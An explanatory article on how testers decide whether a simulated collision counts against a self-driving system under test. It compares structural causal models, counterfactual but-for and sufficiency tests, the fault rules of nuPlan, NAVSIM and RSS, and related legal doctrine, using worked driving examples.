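# Which agent caused the accident? Actual causation and counterfactual blame in simulations with several agents

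## What has to be decided when a simulated accident involves several agents?

Developers test self-driving cars, robots and software assistants in simulations that usually include other agents, such as drivers, pedestrians, customers or other AI systems. Recordings, scripts, learned models or people control these other agents. In such a mixed-agent simulation, the system under test is the AI system whose safety or competence the tester wants to measure. Testers often design runs to provoke a violation, which is any event that the test forbids, such as a collision or a broken traffic rule. After each violation, the tester has to decide whether it counts against the system under test or whether another agent caused it.

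In a simple driving example, car S, the system under test, travels along a straight road at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Car B, which the simulator controls, moves into S's lane 20 m ahead, travelling at a steady 10 m/s. S starts to brake 1.5 s later, at 6 m/s², and hits B about 2.1 s after the lane change, at a relative speed of a little over 6 m/s. Is this collision evidence against S?

Both cars may have caused the crash. It would not have happened if B had stayed in its lane, or if S had braked half a second sooner. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) describes a similar accident, in which a red car overtakes while a green car accelerates from the opposite direction, and the actions of both were necessary for the collision. A tester who has shown that B was a cause therefore still has to check whether S was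 one too.

### Counting too much and excusing too much

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* that counting every collision, the easiest policy, mixes failures of the driving system with crashes that no reasonable driver could have prevented and crashes that depend on unrealistic motion by the other car. They took several programs that generate dangerous traffic and checked whether a reference driver, a model of a careful and competent human, would have avoided each collision. The reference driver would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions from their own program, which they built to produce avoidable conflicts, but only about half that share from the best competing program. A crash count from any of the competing programs would therefore consist mostly of crashes that the reference driver would also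 have had.

This explains the interest in attributable violations, which are violations that a stated test counts against the system under test. But a test can also excuse violations it should count. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, concerns automated cars that braked suddenly, so that other road users ran into them from behind. It lists four crashes, three of them with injuries. The investigation ended in a recall of 258 vehicles, although in most such crashes one would look first at the driver behind. The recall notice from NHTSA (2025) describes software that might brake hard unexpectedly when, for example, a motorcyclist came up fast from the rear. If Zoox's testers had ignored all collisions from behind, this defect would not have affected the score. Some test software offers that option.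 *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a framework in which language models write collision scenarios for a simulator, has a setting to exclude contacts at the rear of the tested car. It estimates fault in the remaining cases from that car's speed at contact and the position of the other vehicle.

An agent may be excused for one part of an accident but not for another. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. According to Cruise, the robotaxi's operator, the car "unavoidably struck her". It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. Even on the company's own account, the human driver's conduct may excuse the impact but not the dragging, so a single verdict on the whole accident would be wrong about one of them.

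### This crash and crashes in general

Actual causation concerns what caused one particular event, whereas general causation (often called "type causation") concerns what tends to cause events of that kind. Halpern, one of the computer scientists who formalised the idea, gives the standard pair of examples in his survey *Actual Causality*: smoking causes cancer, and Willard's smoking for 30 years caused him to get cancer. For S and B, the general claim would be that slow braking tends to produce rear-end collisions. That can be true even if some other slow-braking car crashes for an unrelated reason, such as a push from a third vehicle.

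General patterns in crash statistics settle little about who caused a particular crash. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, sorted 1,493 US crashes of vehicles whose automated driving system had been active in the 30 seconds before impact. Among the light vehicles, the automated car was the one struck in 94% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction and in 95% of backing crashes. Espeland makes no safety claims, and "struck" describes only the contact, not who caused it. In one of the sideswipe reports, a robotaxi had stopped at the curb, its passenger opened a door as an SUV was passing, and the SUV hit the door. Deciding who caused that crash requires examining what the passenger and the SUV's driver did, and perhaps where the robotaxi chose to stop.

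The tester ultimately wants to know how safe S is in general, but the evidence comes from individual crashes, and the tester first has to establish actual causation for each one. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) write in *Responsibility of AI Systems* that actual causation serves to trace a specific outcome back to whoever contributed to it, and that the findings can help prevent similar outcomes.

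### Writing the crash as equations

To say precisely what would have happened otherwise, one needs a model. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that state how each variable depends on others and on outside conditions. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces the idea with a forest fire, a lightning strike and a dropped match. The crash between S and B needs six variables:

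- M is 1 if B moves into S's lane and 0 if it does not.
- R is the delay before S brakes, in seconds.
- A is the strength of S's braking, in m/s².
- G is the gap that remains when S starts to brake, in metres.
- N is the gap that S needs at that moment in order to slow to B's speed without touching it, in metres.
- C is 1 if the cars collide and 0 if they do not.

Outside conditions u₁, u₂ and u₃ set the values of M, R and A. The equations are then:

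- M = u₁, R = u₂, A = u₃
- G = 20 − 10R
- N = 10² / (2A)
- C = 1 if M = 1 and N is greater than G; otherwise C = 0

The 20 is the starting gap, and the 10 is the difference in speed between the cars. An equals sign here works like an assignment in a computer program, in that the right-hand side determines the left. A longer delay shrinks the gap, but shrinking the gap by some other means would not make S slower to react.

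The context is the set of values of all the outside conditions. Together with the equations, it determines everything that happened. In the actual run, u₁ = 1, u₂ = 1.5 and u₃ = 6, so G is 5 m, N is about 8.3 m, and the cars collide. Halpern prefers to keep the equations deterministic and put whatever is uncertain in the context. A simulator's random draws (a sensor error, a simulated driver's hesitation) can go there too, since the tester can record and reuse them.

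An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. Replacing R = u₂ with R = 1 makes S quicker. The gap G becomes 10 m, N stays at 8.3 m, and C becomes 0. Replacing M = u₁ with M = 0 keeps B in its own lane, and C is again 0. In a simulator, the tester intervenes with a counterfactual run, a second run that differs from the original in one specified respect. The tester can then apply the but-for test, the simplest test of causation, by comparing the two outcomes to see whether that one change prevents the crash.

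The model also limits which causes the analysis can find. In Halpern's framework, a cause must be a variable that the equations determine, not an outside condition. B's speed appears above only as part of the constant 10, so within this model nobody can conclude that B's slowness caused the crash. If B's speed had its own variable, it would be a candidate. Halpern gives the example of a traffic accident that an engineer blames on bad road design, a mechanic on bad brakes, a sociologist on the pub near the highway and a psychologist on the driver's depression. He regards all four answers as reasonable, because each speaker takes different things as given. This gives testers reason for some caution, because the choice of variables determines which agents, and which parts of them, the analysis can implicate.

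A model of real driving needs many more than six variables. Howard and Kunze represent each car by a planner that sets goals, a controller that turns the goals into steering and braking, and a body that moves. They compute each time step from the one before. Such a model also lets us ask whether S's planner decided late or its brakes were weak.

### Cause, fault, responsibility, blame and liability

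Everyday speech runs these five notions together. They come apart even in so small an accident as this one.

Cause is what the counterfactual runs have already addressed: S's delay and B's lane change are both causes of the collision.

Fault is the breach of a rule or duty. Under the rule in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, a car that drives into a moving vehicle ahead of it is at fault, so S is at fault. Under the same rule, a car hit from behind is at fault if it was changing lanes, so B would also be at fault if it were the car under test and its lane change still counted as under way at impact.

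An agent can cause an accident without being at fault. Du and Chen (2026) give an extreme example in *Audita*, a method for auditing accidents among robots and language-model agents. A malicious agent plans to issue a harmful command if a certain innocent agent has sent a message, and to behave well otherwise. If the message is sent, it is a but-for cause of the harm, although its sender broke no rule. An agent can also breach a duty without affecting the outcome. Du and Chen therefore report duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as the law of negligence does, and find an agent culpable only if it both breached a duty and made a difference to the outcome.

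An agent's degree of responsibility is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how much its actions contributed to the outcome. On the definition that Halpern reviews, it is 1/(N + 1), where N (a count here, not the distance above) is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action in question. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In the crash, the outcome depends on both S's delay and B's lane change without anything else having to change. S and B therefore each have a degree of 1, so these numbers are not shares of a fixed total.

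Blame depends partly on what the agent knew or should have known. In Halpern's example, one member of a ten-person firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. S would be more to blame if B had signalled for three seconds before moving over than if B had given no warning. Dastani and Yazdanpanah discuss an automated car that hits a pedestrian hidden behind a building. They suggest that the car's lack of information may excuse it, but perhaps not if it could have got the information from other vehicles or roadside cameras.

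Legal liability determines who must compensate whom, and the presence of another cause often makes no difference to the injured person. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Suppose that S's slow braking amounts to a defect and injures S's passenger. B's lane change would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the passenger, because the directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's act. If the injured person were B's driver, and the lane change were that driver's fault, a court could reduce the sum. California's courts treat negligence similarly. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, provides that a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm remains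 responsible even if another person's conduct was also a substantial factor.

Some official bodies deliberately avoid these questions. The US National Transportation Safety Board does not conduct its investigations to determine liability or blame, according to *Nature of investigation* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Crash•Stats, a series of statistical sheets on US road crashes, gives a "critical reason" for each crash, often the last failure in the chain of events, but warns that this is neither the cause of the crash nor an assignment of fault. A simulation log that ends with "S braked late" should carry the same warning.

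### Replayed and reactive agents

In the equations above, B changes lanes because u₁ = 1, whatever S does. B is therefore a replayed agent, one that repeats a recorded path regardless of the system under test. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving system in such a simulation, where the learner controls its own car and all other vehicles follow the paths that real vehicles once took. This helps training, since the human driver's recorded path remains a valid standard of comparison as long as the learner's deviations cannot alter anyone else's behaviour. It also keeps counterfactual runs simple, because changing S does not change what B does.

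But a replayed car does not react, so it will drive into a vehicle that is not where the recording had it. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,636 scenarios in which an automated car departs from its recorded path in a way that requires others to respond. When the other vehicles replayed their recordings, at least one of them collided with the automated car in 83.46% of the scenarios. The researchers chose the scenarios because they require a response, so the figure does not measure how common such collisions are in ordinary tests. The collisions were largely avoidable, however. With replay, an average of 0.98 vehicles per scenario hit the automated car through their own fault. When learned models controlled the traffic and the automated car followed the same path, the average fell to between 0.14 and 0.23 for five of the six models and to 0.62 for the sixth.

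A reactive agent responds to what the system under test does. If B were reactive, the equation for M in the structural model would contain S's position and speed as well as u₁. B might see S approaching and wait, or speed up once it had moved over. An intervention on S could then change B's behaviour too.

Simulated traffic that reacts to the tested car can produce more collisions than traffic that doesn't. *REINS* (2026), a paper on planning a car's path, reports a test on recorded highway traffic in which nearby vehicles switched from replay to a standard car-following model once they began to interact with the tested car. The collision rate of the REINS planner rose from 6.12% to 6.94%, and that of a rival, Plan-R1, rose from 12.78% to 15.36%. Neither planner had changed, so the additional collisions came from how the planners and the new traffic interacted.

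## How do driving benchmarks decide which collisions count?

The quickest way to judge a collision is to apply a fixed rule to the record of the run. The scoring program needs only a map, the vehicles' motion and the point of contact, so no counterfactual run is required. Benchmarks such as nuPlan and NAVSIM judge collisions by the type of contact. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules, the judgment depends on whether each driver fulfilled a defined duty.

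### The collision rule in nuPlan

nuPlan is a benchmark for planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe how they built it from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. Each run starts from a recorded scene and lasts up to 15 s. The documentation of nuPlan (2023) defines "at-fault" collisions as those that a properly performing planner should have prevented. The scoring program does not work out what such a planner would have done, however. It takes the first moment of contact and classifies it:

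- If the tested car was stationary, the collision does not count.
- If the tested car was moving and the other party was stationary, it counts.
- If both were moving and the tested car's front bumper hit the other party, it counts.
- If both were moving and the other party hit the tested car's rear, it does not count.
- If both were moving and they touched at the side, it counts only when the tested car was not wholly inside one lane, for instance because it was changing lanes.

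For side contacts, the documentation treats a marked path through an intersection like a lane. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues) gives a stricter version, in which a side contact counts whenever the tested car is in an intersection or in several lanes.

The result then multiplies the score for the whole run. One at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist gives a multiplier of 0. A single collision with an object such as a traffic cone gives 0.5, and more than one gives 0. Three more multipliers penalise leaving the road, driving into oncoming traffic and covering less than 20% of the distance that the recorded human driver covered. The full score is:

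score = (product of the four multipliers) × (5T + 5P + 4V + 2K) / 16

T is 1 if the car always stays at least 0.95 s away from a collision, assuming everyone keeps their speed and heading. P is the car's progress as a share of the human driver's, V measures compliance with the speed limit, and K is 1 if braking, acceleration and turning stay within comfort limits. A car that would otherwise score 0.9 gets 0.45 if it hits one cone.

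In the crash between S and B, both cars were moving and S's front hit B, so S scores 0 for the run. nuPlan records the speed of impact, but the multiplier depends only on the number of collisions and what the car hit.

### Why hits from behind do not count

According to Dauner and colleagues, only at-fault collisions are penalised because the surrounding traffic is mostly replayed and cannot brake for S. Karnchanachari and colleagues therefore also offer a mode in which the other vehicles follow a simple car-following model, which reduces what they call "false collisions". Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both modes because the researchers consider their behaviour hard to model.

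The reason only partly fits the rule. nuPlan also applies the rule in its reactive mode, where the car behind can brake. If that car still hits S, the tester has more reason to look at what S did. Replay can also produce false collisions at the front, which the rule does count. Dauner and colleagues point out that the simulator contains only objects that were visible to the recording car. If the planner takes a different course from that car, a vehicle can appear directly in front of it. In their tests, even the human drivers' recorded paths scored only 99 out of 100 for collisions.

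The fault rule in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the 2026 benchmark discussed earlier, follows nuPlan's but gives exact thresholds. A car is stationary below 0.1 m/s. Another agent is "ahead" if it lies within a 60° cone in front of the tested car and "behind" if it lies within a 30° sector at the rear. Any other contact is a side contact. Hitting an agent ahead counts when the gap is closing faster than 0.5 m/s. A side or rear contact counts only during a lane change, which means the tested car overlaps at least two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 m. Requiring both conditions avoids wrongly blaming the car on curved or narrow roads. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts, even though they replay recordings here too and cannot move out of the way.

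These thresholds make the verdict easy to reproduce, but a tiny difference in speed can change it. When another vehicle backs into a car's front bumper, the car can be at fault if it was rolling at 0.11 m/s but not if it was rolling at 0.09 m/s.

### NAVSIM's waiver for human violations

NAVSIM took over the rule for planners that work directly from camera and laser data. The planner commits to a four-second path at the start, and the simulator carries it out. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the same reason for the at-fault rule. The first version multiplied the collision result by a road-boundary check and a weighted average of three other terms. *PlanWAM* (2026), which describes a recent driving model, gives this formula:

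score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

NC is the collision result (0, 0.5 or 1), and DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. TTC, EP and C stand for time to collision, progress and comfort.

The second version, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), added a waiver that removes a penalty if the recorded human driver committed the same violation in the same scene. For each rule, the tested car receives 1 if the human scored 0, and its own score otherwise. The waiver is meant to avoid penalties that stem from labelling errors or from sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. The second version also made the surrounding vehicles reactive but kept the at-fault rule. *CodeWAM* (2026), a paper on another driving model, still applies the waiver in tests with replayed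 traffic.

The waiver is a rudimentary comparison with a reference driver, but it compares scores rather than the events behind them. If a labelling error makes the human driver's car overlap a vehicle that was not there, the human scores 0 for collisions. A tested car that hits a different, real vehicle in the same scene then loses no points for that collision.

This should rarely happen with collisions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 103,288 NAVSIM training scenes in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* and found that the waiver applied to at least one score in 12,576 of them, about 12%. Most cases concerned lane keeping, and only ten scenes involved at-fault collisions. In five of those ten, all 16,384 scored candidate paths also failed, which is consistent with either a labelling error or a conflict that no path could avoid. The count is low partly because NAVSIM's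 developers had already removed training scenes in which the human driver scored badly.

The same work suggests that such rules are fast and repeatable. Guo and colleagues scored 16,384 paths in each of 103,288 scenes, which required almost 1.7 billion verdicts on collisions alone. When they reran the program with the same settings, it reproduced every label exactly in all but ten scenes.

However, repeatability depends on the surrounding software. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, ran NAVSIM with a combination of numerical libraries that made the motion calculation unstable. The simulated human driver strayed from the recorded path by a median of 7.2 km and so failed the rules on road boundaries, direction and lane keeping in almost every scene. The waiver then cancelled those penalties for every planner. A "blind" planner, which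 drove straight ahead and received no information about other road users, scored 79.6, while the human driver's own recording scored 74.0. With a stable calculation, the blind planner scored 13.3 and the human 88.9. In a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing only the faulty calculation and leaving the waiver on put the blind planners last again.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Contact rules do not account for how the cars came to be so close. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) addresses this with RSS, a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS rests on five rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if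 you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. In the worst case that the rear driver must allow for, the car in front brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up during its response time and only then brakes. The gap must be at least:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2m)

- d is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car, or 0 if the formula gives a negative number.
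- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the greatest acceleration that the rear car may apply during that time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car must apply afterwards.
- m is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

Suppose S is driving at vᵣ = 20 m/s behind B, which is driving at v_f = 10 m/s. S has a response time ρ of 1 s, during which it accelerates at up to a = 2 m/s², and it then brakes at b = 6 m/s² or harder. B brakes at up to m = 8 m/s². The minimum safe distance d is then 20 + 1 + 40.3 − 6.3, or about 55 m, but B moved over only 20 m ahead of S.

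A situation is dangerous only when the gap is below d and the sideways distance is also below its own minimum, so a gap below d does not by itself put S at fault. The duty to respond depends on which distance became too short last. B was already closer than 55 m while it was in the next lane, so its sideways movement created the danger, and B had a duty to stop moving over. B kept moving over, so it is responsible. If B had moved over 80 m ahead of S, the danger would have begun when S closed to within 55 m, and S would have had to brake at 6 m/s² or more after its response time.

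S may also be responsible. Under the fifth rule, a driver must still try to avoid a collision when another driver breaches a duty, provided that a permitted manoeuvre would prevent it if the other car continued as it was. S could have avoided B even if it had waited 1 s after the lane change before braking at 6 m/s², but it waited 1.5 s. Both cars are therefore in breach under RSS, whereas nuPlan's rule covers only the tested car.

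Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur on a multi-lane road if everyone follows the rules and the assumed limits hold. They admit that the limits involve a choice, and they want regulators to make it. A tester who changes the limits also changes which collisions count. For example, suppose one car follows another and both travel at 20 m/s. If the front car is assumed to brake at no more than 8 m/s², the required gap is about 36 m. If its braking has no limit, the rear driver has to treat it as if it were standing still, and the gap rises to 61 m.

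### Searching for crashes in which the car was at fault

In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the tested car's surroundings and receives rewards for producing likely failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) noted that such searches tend to find unavoidable crashes, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. They changed the reward so that a crash counted only if the tested car had breached RSS in more than a set fraction of the time steps.

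The researchers tried this on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk with one pedestrian. The algorithm controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. They drew 1,000 sequences with each reward and examined those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was most often not at fault. With the RSS reward, the car had broken the rules in every crash, and in most crashes for more than a quarter of the run. In one crash found with the original reward, a pedestrian walked into the side of a car that was slowing down. In one found with the RSS reward, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

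The researchers measured success with the same rule that they rewarded, so the result shows that the search can follow the rule. It is weaker evidence that the car deserved the blame. In the second example, the car failed because of sensor noise that the algorithm had added. Whether that counts as a defect depends on how much noise the car ought to tolerate, which RSS does not specify. Corso and colleagues also set the response time to zero, because their simulated car had no built-in delay, and warned that parameter choices affect which failures the search finds.

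Later work on RSS focused more on proof. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents RSS as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions from which collision avoidance follows as a theorem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses RSS as a case study in formal verification and testing. Researchers have also continued to search for relevant crashes, but Xiao and colleagues, whose program came up earlier, use a reference driver to judge whether a crash was avoidable.

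### Four hard cases

Suppose S stops for no reason in a fast lane. It drives at 20 m/s for 8 s, brakes smoothly to a halt over the next 6 s and stands still for the last second of the run, when another car hits it from behind. S has covered 220 m, while the human driver covered 300 m. nuPlan does not count the collision, because S was stationary. The time-to-collision term excludes cars behind S, and the braking stays within the comfort limits. S loses points only for progress and scores (5 + 5 × 0.73 + 4 + 2) / 16, or about 0.92.

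RSS does no better here. S never braked harder than the 8 m/s² that the driver behind had to expect, so the stop itself broke none of its rules. The duty to evade might require S to move on once the other driver fails to brake, but none of the five rules requires a reason for stopping. Some evidence suggests that excessive caution can cause crashes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that a cautious version of a driving policy collided slightly more often than the normal version, and suggests that hesitation in dense traffic provokes unsafe interactions.

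Now suppose S and a tailgater are both travelling at 20 m/s, only 15 m apart, when S brakes at 7 m/s² although the road ahead is clear. The tailgater hits S while S is still moving. nuPlan does not count this collision either. S loses the comfort term, which caps its score at 14/16, or 0.875, but it would lose that term without a collision too. Under RSS, the tailgater is responsible because it followed closer than 36 m. If S had braked at 9 m/s², it would have exceeded the braking limit and breached a duty too.

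The recalled Zoox cars had a fault of this kind. If other drivers often hit automated cars from behind, the cause could be inattentive drivers, needless braking or both, so counting these collisions would not reveal the fault. The tester would also have to know how closely each driver was following and why the automated car braked.

The rules disagree most when S creeps out of a side road at 0.3 m/s and a crossing car hits its side. Under nuPlan's documentation, the collision does not count if S was wholly inside one marked path through the junction. Under the version that Dauner and colleagues describe, it counts because S was in an intersection. Under the rule in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, it does not count because S was not drifting sideways. If S had stopped with its nose in the other car's way, none of the three would count the collision. Only RSS takes priority into account. It lets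 a car on the minor road enter if the car with priority can still stop in time. With the values used above, a crossing car at 15 m/s needs about 40 m to stop, so S would break this rule if it pulled out when that car was 30 m away, but not if the car was 50 m away.

The contact rules can also be too harsh. Suppose that B cuts in 5 m ahead of S instead of 20 m, still travelling 10 m/s more slowly. To avoid a collision, S would have to brake immediately at 10 m/s², which is more than most drivers or cars could manage. Under nuPlan's rule, S still scores 0, the same as in the 20 m case, where braking half a second sooner would have prevented the collision. RSS treats the two cases differently. Even braking at 8 m/s² with no delay, S would need 6.25 m, so if it had no room to swerve, it had no permitted way to avoid the collision and only B is responsible. This verdict requires calculating what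 would have happened if S had braked, on the simple assumption that B carries on as before.

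## Was the system's action necessary for the accident, and was the other agent's sufficient?

The RSS verdict on the 5 m cut-in depends on calculating what would have happened if S had braked. Counterfactual tests of causation use this kind of calculation for every crash and need no traffic rules. The but-for test changes what one agent did and checks whether the crash still happens. The sufficiency test holds one agent's behaviour fixed, varies the other's over a stated range, and checks whether the crash always happens.

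### The but-for test

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, writes the but-for test in terms of structural equations. Let X be a variable in the model of the crash, such as B's lane change M or S's delay R, and let x be its actual value. X = x is a but-for cause of the collision if both of these conditions hold:

- In the actual run, X = x and C = 1.
- X has at least one other possible value x′ such that, in the same context, setting X to x′ gives C = 0.

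B's lane change and S's 1.5 s delay both meet these conditions, as the earlier counterfactual runs showed. A delay of up to about 1.17 s would have been short enough, because it would have left S the 8.3 m it needs.

Lawyers accept that an accident can have more than one but-for cause. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), a US jury instruction on employment discrimination, explains the but-for test with a car accident. If the defendant ran a red light and the plaintiff failed to signal a turn, each may be a but-for cause. The test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

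Courts also use the test to clear a party who was at fault. In Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee, an English case from 1968, three night watchmen went to a hospital because they had been vomiting since drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not see them and told the nurse by phone to send them home to call their own doctors. One of them, Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later. The judge held that the hospital had breached its duty of care but was not liable for the death, because even if it had admitted Barnett, he would have had little or no chance of receiving the antidote in time.

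The 5 m cut-in is similar. With a delay of 1.5 s, S hits B before starting to brake. But S would also have hit B if it had braked at 6 m/s² immediately, so the delay did not cause the collision. A tester should still record the delay, because the same delay causes a crash when a car cuts in 20 m ahead. The judge had to decide only whether the hospital was liable for one death, whereas the tester wants to know how S will behave in future.

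### Too many causes

If S had set off a minute later, it would not have been there when B changed lanes. Its departure time and its presence on the road are therefore both but-for causes of the crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a similar legal case, in which a railway wrongly delayed a train and a flood struck it much later and much further down the line. The damage would not have happened without the delay, but few people would say the delay caused it.

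The UK Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *R v Hughes* (Hughes and Toulson, 2013). An uninsured driver was driving faultlessly when a man under the influence of heroin veered across the road, hit the driver's camper van and died. Prosecutors charged the uninsured driver with causing the death by driving. The judges accepted that the driving was a but-for cause, but compared it to a tree that the other car might have hit instead. Nobody would say that planting the tree caused the death. The judges held that a driver is guilty of this offence only if something in the driving is open to proper criticism and contributed more than minimally to the death. A driver doing 34 mph in a 30 mph zone would meet that condition if the car could have stopped in time at 30 mph.

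A tester can narrow the test in the same way, by changing only the aspect of S's behaviour that is open to criticism, but must take care over when the change begins. Suppose S was driving at 20 m/s on a road with an 18 m/s limit, and B is a replayed agent. If the tester restarts the simulation 10 s before the lane change with S at 18 m/s, S is 20 m further back when B moves over, and there is no crash. But there is no crash at 25 m/s either, because S has already passed B. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a real case of this kind, in which a speeding train reached a spot just as a tree fell there. Any other speed, higher or lower, would have prevented the accident, so speeding as such was arguably not necessary for it.

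The tester can avoid this coincidence by starting the counterfactual run at the lane change, with the gap still at 20 m. At 18 m/s, S approaches B at 8 m/s and has 8 m left when it starts to brake. It needs only 8² / (2 × 6), or 5.3 m, so it avoids the crash. At 25 m/s, it hits B before braking. The speeding was therefore a cause of the crash, since it left S too little room regardless of how it affected S's position at the lane change.

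### Which alternative, and which outcome?

"If S had braked sooner" is too vague to test, because braking 0.1 s sooner would not have prevented the crash, while braking 0.5 s sooner would have. "If S had braked harder" is vague in the same way. With the actual delay, S had 5 m left and would have needed to brake at 10 m/s² to stop in time. S's weak braking is therefore a but-for cause if the model allows that value, but not if it limits braking to 8 m/s², because S would then have needed 6.25 m to stop.

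Halpern suggests choosing the possible values according to what the agent could do. In his example, a defendant discharged 15 units of effluent. The model should contain only the values 0 and 15 if the defendant could only switch the flow on or off, but also the values in between if the defendant could adjust it. For S, this means finding out what its brakes and tyres could do on that road. The second condition of the but-for test requires only one alternative that prevents the crash, so adding values can create causes but never remove them.

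The answer depends just as much on how the outcome is described. S hit B at a relative speed of about 6.3 m/s. Had it braked 0.1 s sooner, it would have hit B at 5.3 m/s. The 0.1 s delay was therefore necessary for "a collision at 6.3 m/s" but not for "a collision". In the 5 m cut-in, S hit B at the full 10 m/s, and immediate braking would have reduced this to 6.3 m/s. S did not cause that collision but made it worse, which could matter to the people in the cars.

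If the accident is described very exactly, too many things count as its causes again. The official commentary to the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, recommends considering whether the harm would have occurred exactly as it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this eventually makes everything a cause of everything else. A heavier passenger in S would have changed the moment of impact by a few milliseconds, so the passenger's weight would count as a cause of the crash at that precise moment. In tests of driving systems, classifying crashes by a few grades of severity, fixed before the runs, would keep the useful distinctions without making everything a cause.

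### When would S have crashed whatever it did?

To test whether B's behaviour was sufficient for the crash, the tester fixes B's lane change, speed and distance from S, and then tries every response in a stated range for S. If S crashes each time, B's behaviour was sufficient relative to that range.

If S can only brake, at no more than 6 m/s² and with no delay, it needs 10² / (2 × 6), or 8.3 m, to lose 10 m/s of closing speed. B's cut-in is therefore sufficient for the accident if it leaves a gap of less than 8.3 m, but not if it leaves 20 m. The limit rises with the square of the closing speed. If B had stopped dead in S's lane, S would have needed 33 m to lose 20 m/s. A minimum reaction delay also raises the limit, by 10 m for each second of delay in the original case, so the result also depends on how quickly one expects a competent driver to react.

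Allowing S to steer as well as brake can change the answer. Suppose that the next lane is free, that S can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² and that it must move 2 m sideways to clear B. Ignoring the time a car takes to begin turning, the move takes √(2 × 2 / 5), or about 0.9 s. S gets about 9 m closer to B in that time, so steering is no better than braking here. If B is only halfway into the lane and S needs to move just 1 m, the distance falls to 6.3 m. A cut-in at 7 m would then be sufficient for the accident if S may only brake, but not if it may also steer. Steering has a clear advantage at higher closing speeds, because the distance it needs grows in proportion to the speed, while braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If B had stopped across the lane, S could steer around it in 18 m but would need 33 m to brake.

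The range should exclude some physically possible responses, such as avoiding B by swerving into a cyclist. If a driver swerves at the last moment to escape an oncoming car and kills someone else, Hughes and Toulson would not treat the swerve as a cause of death unless the driving was open to criticism. RSS similarly requires evasion only by permitted manoeuvres. Whoever sets the range, whether a regulator, a benchmark's designers or the company that built S, therefore decides part of the verdict. The company has an interest in a narrow range, because more crashes will look unavoidable if fewer responses count as available to S.

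*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example that shows how much this choice matters. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. In the paper's model, each driver can only brake or continue. The lorry is too heavy to stop in time, so it hits the car whenever the uncle brakes, even if the lorry driver brakes too. The paper defines an agent as responsible only if it could have taken an action that guaranteed no collision, whatever the others did. The uncle could have driven on, so he is responsible and the lorry driver is not.

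Under most traffic rules the verdict would be the opposite, because the lorry driver should have kept far enough back to stop. But the model begins when the light changes, so following distance is not among its actions. If the lorry driver could also have chosen to stay further back, the uncle's braking would no longer be sufficient for the crash. The same problem arises for S if the range begins only when B changes lanes. S may have been unable to avoid the collision by then, but perhaps it could have slowed down earlier, when B first signalled.

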